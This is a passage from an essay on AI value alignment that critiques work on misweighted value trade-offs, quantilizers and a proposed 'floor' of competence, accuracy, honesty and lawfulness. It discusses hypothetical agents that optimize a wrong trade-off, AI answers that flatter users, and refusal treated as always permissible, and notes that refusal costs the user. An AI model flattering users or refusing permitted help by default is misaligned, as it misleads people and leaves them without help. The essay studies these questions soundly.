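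Cross and colleagues also consider an agent that values everything people value but trades those things off differently. Their example is a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals served and how much customers enjoy them. If an option can't be improved on one of these without losing some of the other, some agent that values both would rank it highest. The restaurant could therefore end up serving as many meals as possible to customers who get no satisfaction from them. How bad the result can be depends on how people would value the worst such option. It can reach the lowest human value only if the set of available options has an unusual shape.

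Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that such value functions exist, not that training is likely to produce them. A value function with a single spike at the worst outcome looks contrived. They suggest that a preference for simple functions might make it improbable, but note that its probability would depend on the choice of programming language, a difficulty Armstrong and Mindermann also faced. The restaurant example worries me more because getting a trade-off somewhat wrong is an ordinary mistake that doesn't require a contrived function.

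They recommend looking into agents that optimize less, such as *quantilizers*, which choose at random from a top fraction of the options. This is a poor idea with only four railway settings, because choosing from the top two would cause a crash half the time. But if one of a thousand options is wrongly ranked first, an agent choosing from the top hundred would pick it only 1 percent of the time. Limiting optimization works best when bad mistakes are rare among the highly ranked options. The agent can't confirm this from its own list, so it is another assumption about values.

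### A floor instead of a target

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, propose that AI developers commit to minimum standards of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness rather than wait for anyone to work out idealized values. An AI would try to solve the user's problem competently, within the constraints of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. It could adapt to local customs and to people's values as long as it met the minimum standards.

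They contrast this with CEV, which requires solving the whole extrapolation problem. In their view, nearly any set of goals is easier to achieve with accurate beliefs, competent help, honest communication and predictable rules. They call this "an objectivity of means, not of ends". If they are right, the floor is a case of ambiguity tolerance, because it would be worth having under almost every candidate for people's idealized values. They also point out that extrapolation relies on accuracy and competence, since it means working out what people would want if they knew more and thought better.

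This argument supports accuracy and competence more strongly than honesty. Exaggerating how well a treatment works may lead patients to take it more reliably. Kazeev and Phan accept that idealized people might approve of such a lie, but they would forbid it anyway. That may be wise, but they can't justify it by saying that every candidate recommends it. They are assuming that honesty should limit the pursuit of good outcomes, whatever people would want on reflection.

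Kazeev and Phan also assume that people's stated aspirations are a better guide than their immediate reactions. For example, people say they want accurate and honest AI, yet they tend to reward answers that agree with them. I think Kazeev and Phan are right about flattery, but this is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong describes, and people's reactions and statements alone could not establish it.

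Competence requires a goal. Kazeev and Phan note that one could judge educational advice by a student's later earnings, her autonomy or her contribution to civic life. They would judge it by the student's own goal and treat disagreement about the goal as a legitimate difference in values. So the AI must still find out what the student wants. For someone like the woman at the gym, it must also decide whether to serve her present goal or the one she would have if she were less impatient.

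Lawfulness also needs interpretation. They use the term to mean that rules should apply predictably and to everyone, not that every statute is just. An AI could comply with a law that requires it to leave something out, preferably while disclosing the omission, but if a law required it to state a falsehood, no answer could satisfy the floor. They also concede that developers may have to adjust how strictly they enforce honesty based on what users will accept. For example, an AI might write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a testimonial.

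The largest difficulty is that the floor excludes less than Kazeev and Phan want. They argue that it would prevent an AI from adopting majority views they consider harmful, such as support for caste segregation or hitting children. But by their own count, hitting children at home is legal in over 130 jurisdictions. An AI there could give a parent accurate, honest and lawful advice about it, and the advice would be competent if the parent's goal were obedience. To rule it out, the AI has to count harm to the child as bad even when the parent does not. Kazeev and Phan would also allow any value to vary if it respects the floor and no external benchmark shows one side to be correct, and they say that views on gender roles have no such benchmark. Excluding these views therefore takes a further moral commitment, which may be a very good one but isn't among the four.

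The floor also gives little guidance for choosing among options that respect it. All three jobs at the food bank are honest and legal, and a friend who knew every relevant fact about them would still have to decide how much weight to give company. Kazeev and Phan describe refusal as an option that always satisfies the constraints. If the friend declined to pick a job, the volunteer would get neither the 20 that deliveries might be worth to her nor the 6 that lunch would be worth under either candidate.
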